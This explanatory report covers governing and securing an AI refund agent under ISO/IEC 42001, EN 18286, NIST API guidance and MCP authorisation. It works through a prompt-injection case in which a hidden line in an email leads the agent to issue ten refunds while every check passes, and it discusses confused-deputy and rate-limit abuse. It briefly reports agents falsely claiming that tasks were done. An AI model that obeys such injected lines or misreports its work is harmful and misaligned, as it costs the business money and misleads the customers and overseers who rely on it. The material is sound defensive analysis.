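The controls in A.4 cover the resources behind an AI system. A.4.2 requires organisations to document these resources in general, and the other controls deal with data (A.4.3), tooling (A.4.4), computing (A.4.5) and people (A.4.6). The payments API appears to belong under "tooling", but the guidance on A.4.4 mostly concerns resources for building models, such as data-preparation tools and evaluation methods. An organisation could document all of those and still omit the systems its agent changes in operation.

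A better record for the retailer would list every tool the agent can call, along with each tool's API request, permissions, version and owner. It should also include the exact tool description the model reads, because a changed description was enough to redirect the agent in the NSA's WhatsApp case. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular versioned snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policy settings, so that a provider can tell whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

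The controls in A.6 cover the system from its objectives to its release. The examples below are one way to apply them to the refund agent.

| Control | Possible evidence | What the retailer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.1.2 and A.6.1.3: objectives and processes for responsible development | A goal that every refused customer can reach a person, with a design review that checks it | Which goals take priority when they conflict |
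| A.6.2.2: requirements and specification | One refund per order, up to $100, for delivered goods only | Whether software enforces each rule or the prompt merely states it |
| A.6.2.3: design documentation | The prompt, model version, tool list and memory settings | How much detail allows someone to reconstruct the system |
| A.6.2.4: verification and validation | Test results for valid, invalid and malicious emails | How many failures are tolerable |
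| A.6.2.5: deployment | A release plan, signed approvals and a way to restore the previous version | Who may waive a release condition |
| A.6.2.7: technical documentation | Different versions for staff, auditors and the payments company | How much of the prompt to disclose |

Controls A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 extend this to monitoring and event logs once the agent is running.

The test results need the most caution. Nannini and colleagues report that researchers have almost no validated instruments for evaluating agents' behaviour, particularly where several agents work together. Tools do not always return the same results and agents vary between runs, so the retailer should put each test email through the agent several times and keep the failures along with the successes. Even a perfect score on fifty emails would not show that the agent can resist an attacker who writes a new one.

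### Intended use and what customers learn

The A.9 controls concern the use of AI systems. A.9.2 requires processes for responsible use, A.9.3 requires objectives for it, and A.9.4 requires the organisation to ensure that the system is used according to its intended purpose and documentation. The retailer might define the refund agent's purpose as deciding claims for damaged or missing goods, refunding up to $100 to the original card, and replying to the customer who made the claim. It could exclude goodwill payments, address changes and access to other customers' orders.

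The refund agent can act outside its intended use even when every employee follows the rules, whereas most software does so only when a person misuses it. A written purpose therefore needs matching limits on what the agent can do. Open Security Architecture supports this reading by linking A.9.4 to security controls on access enforcement, information flow and least functionality. If the retailer's document excludes address changes but the agent's account can make them, an auditor can identify the gap without evaluating the model.

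The A.8 controls cover communication. A.8.2 requires information for users, A.8.3 a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts, and A.8.4 a plan for telling users about incidents. A.8.5 requires the organisation to determine what it must report to interested parties. It is hard for the retailer to decide who the "user" is. ISO/IEC list AI users separately from AI subjects, who include the people whose data a system processes. The employees who supervise the refund agent are clearly users, but the customer with the broken kettle could be either. The retailer could read A.8.4 narrowly and tell its staff, but not its customers, about an incident.

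The retailer can resolve this by including customers among the people to notify in its incident plan. It might assign someone to contact anyone whose order details the agent disclosed and set a deadline, since ISO/IEC 42001 does not set one. CEN-CENELEC's draft has deadlines for reporting serious incidents to authorities: two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other cases. Ten unwarranted refunds would probably not count as serious under the draft's definition, but a disclosure of personal data might if it breached obligations that protect fundamental rights.

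The AI Act adds a more specific duty towards customers. Article 50 requires organisations to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and Nannini and colleagues say it covers customer-service agents. They extend the concern to everyone an agent affects, including people who receive its emails or whose accounts it changes. The refund agent's reply could state that an automated system handled the claim, give the reason for any refusal and explain how to reach a person.

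The reply also has to be true. In a study of deployed agents by Shapira and colleagues, which the same paper cites, agents reported completing tasks when the underlying systems showed they had not. The retailer's software should therefore base the message "your refund has gone through" on the payment company's confirmation, not on the model's report. Documenting this design would make the customer message useful evidence under A.8.

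### When a tool or prompt changes

Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when the organisation faces significant changes. The standard does not define "significant" for an agent. A new tool is easy to recognise as a change, but changing one sentence in the prompt can affect thousands of claims. Open Security Architecture connects A.6.2.5 to change control and restrictions on who may make changes, so it would be reasonable to treat every edit to the live prompt as a small deployment.

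The retailer could set its own triggers:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff correct a spelling mistake in the greeting | Record the new version and rerun the standard tests |
| Staff tell the agent to be "stricter with repeat claims" | Reassess the impact on customers before release |
| Finance raises the limit from $100 to $200 | Reassess financial risk and the need for approval |
| Developers add a tool that changes delivery addresses | Repeat both assessments, because the agent can now affect people in a new way |
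| The supplier replaces the underlying model | Rerun all tests and reassess if results leave the agreed range |
| An MCP server changes a tool's description | Stop using the tool until someone reviews the change |
| Refusals double although nobody edited anything | Investigate, then reassess if the agent's behaviour or the claims have changed |

Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, a provider can avoid repeating a full assessment for every routine update by describing certain changes in advance, testing them and setting numerical limits for acceptable results. The provider also considers how the changes interact and their combined effect. For example, the retailer might assess refund limits between $50 and $100 together, then change the limit within that range without repeating the full assessment.

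Changes to an agent are hardest to detect when they have no release date. Nannini and colleagues separate expected variation, such as an agent choosing from a documented list of tools, from learning after deployment and from unplanned drift. An agent with persistent memory may slowly change how it handles claims, and one with several tools may combine them in ways that nobody assessed. A provider that cannot replay what the agent did, and with which settings, may be unable to tell drift from ordinary variation. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent rule, although ISO/IEC warn in its introduction that systems that keep learning need special consideration.

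### Whose risk the standard manages

Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is structurally unsuited to replace prEN 18286, because it manages risk to the organisation while the European standard manages risk to people outside it. They doubt that an annex could reconcile these different accountability structures. If they are right, a retailer's management system could work very well at protecting the company's money and reputation while its AI agent's mistakes harm customers.

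The definitions give the argument some support. ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative. CEN-CENELEC define it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a retailer could count a wrongly refused refund as a favourable deviation in its budget. The European definition covers only harm, which a note to it says includes economic harm.

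ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to manage risk to outsiders. The objection is too sweeping because it understates the duty to assess impacts. That duty is in the main clauses as well as in Annex A, so a company seeking certification can't remove it by marking the A.5 controls "not applicable". The organisation must also consider the results in its risk assessment, where Clause 6.1.2 covers consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. A retailer that calculated only its own losses from the refund agent would not conform.

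A narrower version of the objection survives. The retailer could find that the agent wrongly refuses 3% of valid claims, document the effect on customers, accept it under its own criteria and still conform. The European draft ties the provider to legal requirements instead. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that "quality" in the draft refers to regulatory compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, where an ordinary quality standard would consider customer satisfaction. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as compliance with the whole Act. (Smith is also one of the authors who raised the objection.)

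Even under the European draft, prEN 18286, the provider's own risk management system determines whether risks remain acceptable. The draft leaves the details of that system to the EU AI Act and to a separate standard, prEN 18228, which a provider may use in whole or in part. Its table of legal coverage treats the risk-management part as covered only if the system complies with Article 9 of the Act. Much of the protection for outsiders therefore comes from the Act and prEN 18228, so comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with prEN 18286 alone exaggerates the difference between them.

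The two management standards also share a good deal of text. CEN-CENELEC marks passages on leadership, policy, objectives and corrective action as adapted from ISO/IEC 42001, and includes an annex that matches most of the main clauses of the two standards. The strategy for regulatory compliance has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. A company with a certified management system could reuse much of it in Europe but would have to add the legal requirements.

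prEN 18286 is no longer a draft. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert records its adoption on 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July, and the Estonian standards body presented a national edition in EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) three weeks later.

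EN 18286 has been published, but a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the corresponding parts of the AI Act only after the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. Lumenova AI (2025), on a page it updated after publication, reported that this had not yet happened. CEN-CENELEC already call EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act, so a buyer who sees that description in a supplier's brochure should still check the Official Journal for the citation. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not create the presumption.

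For the refund agent, the European standard, EN 18286, may matter less than the dispute suggests. Its published scope primarily covers organisations that supply high-risk AI systems or put them into service. Under Nannini and colleagues' taxonomy, a customer-service agent becomes high-risk if it feeds into decisions such as those on credit or insurance, and handling ordinary refunds does not. A retailer that buys its agent would also usually be a deployer under the Act, while EN 18286 addresses providers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers users as well as providers, so its impact assessment may benefit this retailer's customers more than EN 18286, which the retailer has no duty to follow.

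### Chains of agents

Suppose the retailer's agent refers damaged-parcel cases to a second agent, which files claims against the courier. The courier's own agent then docks a driver's pay. The driver never wrote to the retailer and is not on its list of affected people. Three more specialised ISO/IEC documents, on impact assessment, transparency and human oversight, are relevant to this problem.

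ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is guidance on impact assessment. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, it covers how and when to perform assessments, how to document them, and how to integrate them into an organisation's risk management and AI management system. It would help the retailer where ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify a method. Nannini and colleagues consider its process for identifying affected people well suited to a single agent. When one agent delegates to others, however, people affected further down the chain may fall outside the first agent's assessment, and Nannini and colleagues find no method in ISO/IEC 42005 for following that chain.

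ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, is a taxonomy of the information an organisation might disclose about an AI system. The retailer could use it to decide which information belongs in a customer notice and which in a technical file. Nannini and colleagues recommend it as the reference taxonomy for transparency across several parties. A shared vocabulary would help the retailer and the courier exchange information about their agents, but they would still have to agree who tells the driver that an automated decision affected the driver's pay.

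ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, is also guidance, and was still a draft when it entered a ballot in November 2025. According to Nannini and colleagues, it assumes a bounded system whose separate outputs go to a human reviewer, and it does not treat a group of connected agents as one system. That approach works for a manager who approves a $150 refund. In the courier case, a reviewer at each company might see one reasonable step, such as a damage report or a payroll adjustment, and nobody would review the whole sequence from the customer's email to the change in the driver's wages.

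CEN-CENELEC's draft addresses the problem slightly more directly. When planning how to monitor a system after release, a provider must consider interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and a note mentions dependencies between them. The retailer could use this to justify tracking what happens to its damage reports after they leave the company. But the draft does not set out a joint assessment, and the courier would have to agree to share the records.

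## Authentication and authorisation of agents that call APIs

The retailer can name an owner for its refund agent, but the payments API receives only a request and its credentials. The API's operator must use these to establish who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may make this refund (authorisation). SP 800-228 has clear rules for both, which work fairly well when the agent does what its owner intended but much less well when a stranger's email has misled it.

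### Two identities on every request

Under SP 800-228, every API call has at least two identities: the software that sends the request and the user for whom it acts. Chandramouli and Butcher give the example of an API key that identifies the software and an OAuth token that identifies the user. OAuth is a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and a token is the data the program presents as proof of that access. When one internal program calls another, the second identity is a service account instead of a user.

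REC-API-11 covers authentication. Both identities must be cryptographically verifiable, so that the receiving service can check a digital signature instead of trusting a name in the request. The service must also check the expiry date. Credentials should be short-lived and sent in request headers, not in web addresses. The refund agent's program should keep its tokens out of the model's input, because a hidden instruction could make the model copy them into an email.

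In SP 800-228, Chandramouli and Butcher accept API keys as one way to identify software. *Back to the Future*, a later NIST post about agents, is much more critical of them, because a static key gives broad access to the API and does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it. A retailer could therefore follow SP 800-228 and still use a kind of credential that NIST's identity specialists now warn against.

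REC-API-12 covers authorisation. The software must have permission to call the endpoint (one particular operation, such as "create refund"), and the user must have permission to take that action on that resource. Both checks have to pass, so a request gets only the permissions that the two identities share:

permitted actions = software's permissions ∩ user's permissions

Suppose a retailer lets a customer-service worker refund up to $200 and change delivery addresses, but limits the worker's agent to refunds of $100. If the agent's own identity can reach only the refund and order-lookup endpoints, the worker can't use the agent to change an address. But these permissions don't enforce the $100 limit, because they control which endpoints the agent can call, not how much it can refund. To enforce the limit, the retailer would need attribute-based access control, which takes facts about the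 request into account. REC-API-12.1 recommends it for calls between services.

### Bot detection and legitimate bots

Some of the neighbouring advice fits agents badly. REC-API-10 recommends bot detection early in the chain of checks, even before authentication, so that a flood of requests can't overwhelm the login system. REC-API-11-1 adds account lockouts, multi-factor login, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be hard for software) and checks that respond to unusual login behaviour. These controls could block the refund agent, which is an authorised bot that works all night, sends requests faster than any employee and has no phone to receive a login code.

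Most of the conflict goes away if the agent never uses a login page. REC-API-11-1 mainly addresses guessed passwords and stolen accounts, and a program with its own certificate has no password to guess. The retailer's gateway could ask for that certificate when the connection opens, before bot detection examines any request, and then apply different thresholds to known agents, but it should not exempt them from every general check. Chandramouli and Butcher point out that a developer can overload an internal service by accident more easily than an outside attacker can on purpose, and an agent stuck in a loop could do the same.

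The conflict remains when an agent uses a person's login. NIST reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. If an employee also lets the agent read the inbox that receives one-time codes, a successful multi-factor login no longer shows that a human was present.

A customer's own shopping agent is even harder to authenticate. The retailer has little or no control over how the agent identifies itself and may be unable to distinguish it from the customer. Blocking it could turn away a legitimate buyer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

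### Exchanging credentials at a gateway

Few companies can immediately attach both a user identity and a software identity to every request, because older systems use different kinds of credential. Section 2.7 of SP 800-228 proposes that a gateway translate these credentials into one standard form for users and one for software, so that each application behind the gateway needs only one set of rules.

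Chandramouli and Butcher begin with software that acts without a user, such as a nightly job that touches many people's data. An application could make an exception for the job, but every exception is another chance to skip a check for the wrong caller. They recommend a service account, which represents the job in the same directory as human users. The exchange then works like this:

1. The job connects to the gateway and proves its identity as software.
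2. The gateway exchanges that identity, through the user authentication system, for the service account's credential.
3. The gateway attaches this credential to the request in the place reserved for the user and forwards it.
4. The application checks the service account's permissions as it would check anyone else's.

A request can also identify the user but not the calling software. This happens when a cloud provider's gateway logs the user in and forwards the request without identifying the program that sent it. The company may be able to configure the gateway to pass on the program's certificate, and then convert it into an internal token. The first internal hop then involves three identities: the gateway, the original program and the user. Chandramouli and Butcher allow the gateway to authorise the original program and then drop its identity, which keeps the internal rules simple but loses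 information.

If a request already carries both identities in an old format, the gateway exchanges each for its modern equivalent. For requests that leave the company, an outgoing gateway checks the internal identities and swaps them for the credential the outside service expects. A central token server can hold the mapping between formats and issue the new credentials.

Exchanging credentials also creates the risk of a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for a caller who lacks that authority. A gateway that holds many credentials is a likely candidate. Suppose the retailer's outgoing gateway stores one credential for the refund agent and another that lets the finance department pay any supplier. If a forged header makes the gateway use the finance credential for the refund agent's request, the agent can pay suppliers.

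Chandramouli and Butcher want stronger checks before any such system releases a credential. They also suggest splitting the deputy into parts that each hold one credential, ideally with a gateway for every application. The refund agent's gateway then has no finance credential to misuse. This is a good defence against mixed-up credentials, but it doesn't stop a person from tricking the agent into misusing its own credential.

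### The refund agent's tokens

The scheme could produce the tokens below when applied to the refund agent. The claims agent is the sub-agent that seeks compensation from the courier for damaged parcels.

| Case | Hop | Software identity | User identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a customer in web chat | Website to refund agent | Website's certificate | Customer's login token |
| | Refund agent to order API | Refund agent's certificate | Customer's token, reissued for the order API |
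| For an employee | Staff tool to refund agent | Staff tool's certificate | Employee's login token |
| | Refund agent to order API | Refund agent's certificate | Employee's token, reissued for the order API |
| Through a sub-agent, for an employee | Refund agent to claims agent | Refund agent's certificate | Employee's token, reissued for the claims agent |
| | Claims agent to order API | Claims agent's certificate | Employee's token, reissued for the order API |
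| Any refund | Outgoing gateway to payments company | Retailer's credential with that company | Usually none; the order number travels as ordinary data |

The payments company can confirm that the retailer sent the refund, but it probably can't check which employee or customer requested it. The outgoing gateway is therefore the last place where the retailer can check both identities.

The customer with the cracked kettle wrote an email and never logged in, so the web-chat case does not apply. An email's sender address is easy to forge, so it should not count as authentication. The agent has to look up the order under its own service account, and if that account can handle anyone's claim, it can read anyone's orders. Both identities on the request then belong to the retailer, and the customer appears only as text. The retailer could improve on this by replying with a link to a page where the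 customer logs in and confirms the claim.

### What the two identities leave out

When the claims agent calls the order API, its request identifies the claims agent and the employee, but not the refund agent that decided to involve the claims agent. The employee may have asked only for a refund and may not know about the claim against the courier. The two identities show which software made the call and in whose name, but not who passed the task on, what the task was or how much authority went with it.

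Delegation means giving an agent authority to act for a person or another agent within stated bounds. A record of it would need the whole chain of parties, the task, the limits and an expiry time. Permissions should also shrink, or at least not grow, at each step:

employee's permissions ⊇ refund agent's permissions ⊇ claims agent's permissions

SP 800-228 sets two identities as the minimum, so it allows more, but it does not define a format for a chain of agents. NIST mentions two specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a narrow, detailed permission, which for the retailer might be "refund order 4417 once, up to $40" instead of "refunds". Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that the authorisation narrows with each delegation.

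NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial products, is considering how to demonstrate such techniques. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public for help with questions that include these:

- How should an organisation handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone?
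- How can an agent prove its authority for one specific action, and convey what it intends?
- What does least privilege mean for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, may its user see the combined result?
- Which controls limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded?

Least privilege means granting only the permissions that a task needs. This is easy to do for a script that always makes the same three calls. For an agent that plans its own steps, the organisation has to either guess which permissions the agent will need and grant extra, or let it request more as it works.

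Booth and colleagues propose to build on existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, which gives software cryptographic identities. They limit the project to agents inside a company, where it has more control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The project would therefore cover the refund agent but not the customer's shopping agent.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November 2026 about NIST's next steps. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. The project is eventually to produce a practice guide with worked examples.

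In its follow-up post, NIST says many of the problems with agents, such as shared passwords and excessive access, have troubled identity management for decades. That seems right for those two problems, but it is less convincing for delegation through several agents, where the post relies on emerging specifications.

### Authorisation in MCP

Many agents will obtain their tokens through the Model Context Protocol, so its rules matter as much in practice as NIST's. The revision of 28 July 2026, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), builds on OAuth 2.1. For a server that an agent reaches over the web, the process is roughly this:

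1. The agent's program sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the address of its authorisation details, usually with a list of the permissions ("scopes") that the request needs.
2. The program finds the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and identifies itself there.
3. A browser page asks the user to approve the access.
4. The program receives a temporary code and exchanges it for an access token. It has to specify which MCP server the token is for.
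5. The program attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must reject any token meant for a different server.

If a later call needs more permission, the server should refuse it and list the missing scopes. The program can then request a broader token, a process the specification calls step-up authorisation.

The companion page, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), forbids an MCP server from passing the agent's token on to another API. If the retailer's MCP server calls the payments company, it needs a separate token from that company's authorisation server. This stops one service from accepting a token meant for another, but it does not ensure that the new token identifies the employee behind the call, so the call to the payments company has the same delegation gap as before.

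The page also covers a confused deputy problem specific to MCP. A server that connects many programs to one outside API may use a single registration for all of them, which could let an attacker with a stolen authorisation code get a token without the user's consent. Such a server must ask for the user's consent separately for each program that registers with it dynamically.

Step-up authorisation can cause a program's permissions to accumulate over a long task. When the program asks for new scopes, it should also ask for those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. If it acts on its own behalf rather than for a user, the Model Context Protocol specification lets it abandon the request instead of seeking wider access. This is probably the safer choice for an unattended refund agent, because nobody is present to judge whether the need for wider access came from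 a real claim or a hidden instruction.

Authorisation remains optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine and uses the standard local connection should not follow the web authorisation process, and instead takes its credentials from its environment. These credentials may well be static keys of the kind that NIST criticises.

The July 2026 revision of MCP made six changes to authorisation. Programs must now check the sender's name on an authorisation response if the response includes one, and must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another. Tabata (2026) stresses in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, that none of the six introduces a fundamentally new concept, and sees MCP as applying established identity practice. Tigera, a security vendor, agrees in *MCP's Auth Hardening* that the changes fix real failures, but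 objects that they only harden how a program authenticates to a server. Agent identity, authorisation of each request, delegation and audit stay outside the specification.

Tigera is right about delegation but slightly too harsh about individual requests. The specification allows but does not require a server to work out the scopes a call needs from its arguments, so the retailer's server could ask for an extra scope for any refund above $100.

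The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit known for its list of security controls, has written an MCP guide with two vendors, Astrix Security and Cequence Security. The central rule in the guide's summary, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, is that "a model request is not an authorization decision". The server or gateway has to check the identity, the token and its scope, and the access list for each tool. The organisation should deny any new capability a server adds until someone has reviewed it. These rules are stricter than MCP's own requirements, and a retailer could adopt them without waiting for the protocol to change.

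It is unclear how many MCP servers check credentials properly. *MCP OAuth Authentication Guide 2026*, a post on a personal blog, claims that only 8.5% of servers use OAuth, but gives no sample or method alongside the figure. It also calls OAuth mandatory for remote servers, although the current specification makes authorisation optional. Even if the figure is accurate, the other 91.5% are not necessarily open to anyone, since some may check an API key and others run only on one machine.

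For a scan to be convincing, the researchers would need to explain how they found the servers and whether they could call a tool without credentials, not just connect. The search method matters because a search of public code includes servers that nobody runs, and a search of internet addresses misses servers inside company networks.

### Old API flaws in agent tools

NIST's newest draft on APIs, SP 800-228A, has a section on agents. In the draft, *Guidelines for the Secure Deployment of RESTful Web APIs*, Chandramouli and Butcher (2026) extend their earlier guideline to the most common type of web API. NIST took comments on it from 18 May to 2 July 2026. The section on agents cites articles by security and software companies, so it is better evidence of how an attack could work than of how often attacks happen.

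The draft also describes the specific form that six entries in the OWASP list take in web APIs. The table below applies four of them to the refund agent's tools and adds API2, which the draft classes as a risk common to all API types.

| OWASP entry | What could go wrong | A narrower design |
|---|---|---|
| API1, object level authorisation | The model fills in another customer's order number, and the tool returns that order | Take the customer's identity from the login token and search only that customer's orders |
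| API2, authentication | The order server accepts an expired token, or no token | Check signature, expiry and intended server on every request |
| API3, property level authorisation | The tool returns an internal fraud score with the order, and the model quotes it in a reply | Return only the fields the agent needs, and reject unexpected fields in requests |
| API5, function level authorisation | A tool for reading orders also accepts a request to delete them | List the permitted operations for each tool and refuse all others |
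| API8, misconfiguration | A developer's test server accepts connections from any website | Restrict where the server listens and which origins it accepts |

API1 deserves the most attention because an agent with a broad service account can make the flaw hard to notice. SP 800-228 distinguishes missing authorisation from incorrect authorisation, where an application runs a check but uses the wrong identity, permission or resource. For example, if the order API checks the agent's service account, which is allowed to read every order, the check passes and one customer can receive another's data.

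The draft recommends long random order numbers, so that an attacker can't find other orders by counting upwards. This helps less with an agent, because its search tool can supply real numbers. Taking the owner's identity from a signed token is a better defence, because the model can't change it by filling in a different field. The customer must be logged in for this to work, which is another reason for the retailer not to settle claims from email alone.

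Agents may also combine permitted calls in ways the developers never intended. Chandramouli and Butcher give the example of a call that fetches a discount followed by one that applies several vouchers, which together break the pricing rules. Checking permissions for each endpoint separately would not prevent this, because the agent is allowed to make both calls.

### When every check passes

The customer's email with the hidden line asks for refunds on that customer's last ten orders, and the model proposes ten calls. Each one goes through the checks:

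1. The connection is encrypted.
2. The certificate belongs to the refund agent.
3. The agent may call the refund endpoint.
4. The user credential belongs to the agent's service account and has not expired.
5. The service account may refund these orders, as it may refund any customer's.
6. The request has the right fields, a real order number and an amount below $100.

The retailer pays out about $400 because the gateway had a rule that allowed the refunds. Nobody has stolen a credential or broken into a server, and the retailer has followed REC-API-11 and 12. It has also followed the Center for Internet Security's central rule, since the gateway made the decision and not the model.

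Chandramouli and Butcher describe almost the same attack in the draft SP 800-228A. They consider it nearly impossible to detect with a traditional web application firewall, which filters out hostile requests. They recommend three controls against threats from agents: strict validation of each request's format, short-lived tokens limited to the endpoints that the task needs, and human confirmation of high-stakes calls. Of these controls, only human confirmation would stop the ten refunds.

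| Control | Effect on the ten refunds |
|---|---|
| Strict format checks | None, because every request is well formed |
| A token that lasts five minutes | None, because ten calls take seconds |
| A token limited to order lookup and refunds | None, because the attack needs nothing else |
| A token limited to this customer's orders | None, because all ten orders are this customer's |
| A manager's approval above $100 | None, because each refund is about $40 |
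| A token for one refund on one order | Blocks at least nine |
| A person's approval for any second refund to a customer within a month | Holds at least nine until someone looks |

The controls that had no effect here are still worth having. For example, if the hidden line had asked for another customer's address, a token limited to the sender's own orders would have stopped the lookup.

Limiting a token to one order is a safeguard only if something other than the model chooses the order. The customer could log in and select the kettle on a form, and the retailer's software could then create a permission to refund that order before the agent reads the complaint. If the model can obtain a token for any order number it produces, the hidden line will lead it to request ten tokens and make ten refunds.

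The retailer could also separate reading emails from paying refunds. One agent reads the email and fills in a short claim with an order number and a reason, but has no access to payments. Ordinary software then checks the claim against the order record and allows one refund per claim. The hidden line can still corrupt the claim, but the agent that reads it can't issue a refund. This design is less flexible, since an unusual case, such as one email about three broken items, has to go to a person.

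NIST warns that human approval can lead to consent fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests start to click "allow" without thinking. The draft's example of a high-stakes call is one named "send_money", which, read literally, would include every $40 refund. An employee who approves 300 refunds a day is unlikely to examine each one closely. If employees approve only unusual refunds, such as a second one for the same customer, they have fewer decisions to make and more reason to examine each one.

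NIST also mentions having a person approve a "flight plan" for the agent's actions. In the kettle example, the plan might allow one order lookup, one refund of up to $40 and one reply. Anything else would need new approval. The software around the model would have to enforce the plan.

The draft requires the confirmation step to be outside the agent's control, whichever form the approval takes. The approval screen should therefore get the order, the amount and the customer's earlier refunds directly from the retailer's systems. If it shows only the agent's summary, the hidden line may have influenced that summary too, and the employee could approve ten refunds described as one.

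## Rate limits, quotas and spending limits

An agent with valid credentials can still make too many calls or spend too much money, so API guidance also recommends limiting how much each caller may use. The most familiar limit, a cap on requests over a few minutes, protects servers well but the retailer's money much less.

### What OWASP and NIST recommend

According to number 4 on the OWASP list, *Unrestricted Resource Consumption*, an API is vulnerable if any one of eight limits is missing or badly set. These include limits on running time, memory, upload size, operations per request and spending with outside providers. OWASP gives three examples:

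- A social network sends password-reset codes through a provider that charges $0.05 per text message. An attacker's script requests tens of thousands of codes and costs the company thousands of dollars in minutes.
- An API caps both requests and picture sizes, but an attacker packs 999 uploads into one request and the server runs out of memory.
- A popular file grows to 18 GB, which is too large for a cache that stops at 15 GB. Customers download it as usual, and the monthly bill rises from about $13 to $8,000 without any attack.

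According to OWASP's release notes, which Akamai quotes, the 2023 edition emphasizes consumption itself more than its pace. That change suits agents, which can do a lot of damage even when they act slowly.

For number 6, on sensitive business flows, OWASP tells companies to identify the processes that could harm them if overused and choose protections for each, according to ThreatX's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* (2024), a vendor's page that quotes the entry at length. *API 06:2023 — Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* recommends the common protection of looking for "impossibly quick transactions" and responding with a CAPTCHA. This check could block the refund agent, as could the login checks in REC-API-11-1.

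In SP 800-228, Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish computing resources from what they call physical resources, which include text messages, card charges and expensive third-party services. They report that organisations adopting AI commonly overuse costly AI APIs by accident and face large unplanned expenses, but give no figures. REC-API-15 and REC-API-16 contain the main limits:

- Rate limits cap requests over a short period to protect a system and share it fairly, so they can be approximate. Quotas cap total use over a long period, often a month, and usually follow what the customer pays for, so they must be strict.
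- Limits should apply to each caller. If a service accepts 1,000 requests per five minutes in total, one caller can use up everyone's share. The example for a single user is 83 requests per five minutes.
- The period should be short, such as one or five minutes. A caller that exceeds a daily limit may lose access for hours, while one that exceeds a five-minute limit soon recovers.
- A separate cap should restrict how many requests are in progress at once.
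- Every request needs a timeout. An operation that should take five seconds gets six.
- Requests, responses and searches need maximum sizes. If a typical user has 100 items, a page of results might stop at 1,000.
- Use of third-party APIs needs hard limits.

Appendix C lists seven types of limit with sample values, such as a quota of 500,000 calls a month, or 100 requests a day for free users and 10,000 for paying ones. None of them caps an amount of money. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend spending controls, but these cover what an organisation buys from its suppliers, whereas the refund agent's largest cost is the money it pays out.

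### The token bucket

For setting thresholds, REC-API-16 recommends established methods such as the token bucket. The "tokens" are units in a counter and have nothing to do with access tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. If *n* tokens remained after the last request and *t* seconds have passed, the bucket now holds:

tokens = min(*b*, *n* + *r* × *t*)

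If there is at least one token, the gateway accepts the request and removes one. Otherwise it refuses the request or makes it wait. In any period of *T* seconds, the number of accepted requests is therefore at most:

*b* + *r* × *T*

The first term allows bursts, and the second sets the long-run rate. For 83 requests per five minutes, *r* is 83/300, or one token every 3.6 seconds. With a bucket of ten tokens, an agent that has been idle can send ten requests at once, which is enough for all ten fraudulent refunds.

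A bucket of ten tokens, refilled at 83 tokens per five minutes, can slightly exceed the nominal limit by allowing 93 requests in the first five minutes. A bucket of 83 would allow 166. A simple counter that resets every five minutes can also allow 166, if a caller sends 83 requests just before the reset and 83 just after it. To guarantee no more than 83 requests in any five minutes with a bucket of ten, the retailer would have to refill it at 73 tokens per five minutes.

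The same method can limit spending. If the gateway removes 40 tokens for a $40 refund, a bucket that holds 200 tokens and refills at 100 an hour allows five refunds immediately and one more every 24 minutes. Half of the ten refunds would have to wait, which gives someone time to notice them.

### The refund agent under NIST's example limit

Suppose a hidden instruction tells the agent to refund every order it can find, and the payments API applies the limit of 83 requests per five minutes. If each request is a $40 refund, the agent can pay out:

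83 × $40 = $3,320 in five minutes

Now suppose the retailer has divided the work among twelve sub-agents, each with its own credential, and the API counts requests by credential:

12 × 83 = 996 requests, and 996 × $40 = $39,840 in five minutes

A single agent would need an hour to pay out as much. Separate credentials are good practice for identifying who did what, but here they multiply the allowance by twelve.

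A budget of $2,000 for the whole task has a different effect:

$2,000 ÷ $40 = 50 refunds

One agent working at the permitted rate uses up the budget in about three minutes, and twelve use it up in about 15 seconds. The loss is $2,000 in both cases if all the sub-agents share one budget.

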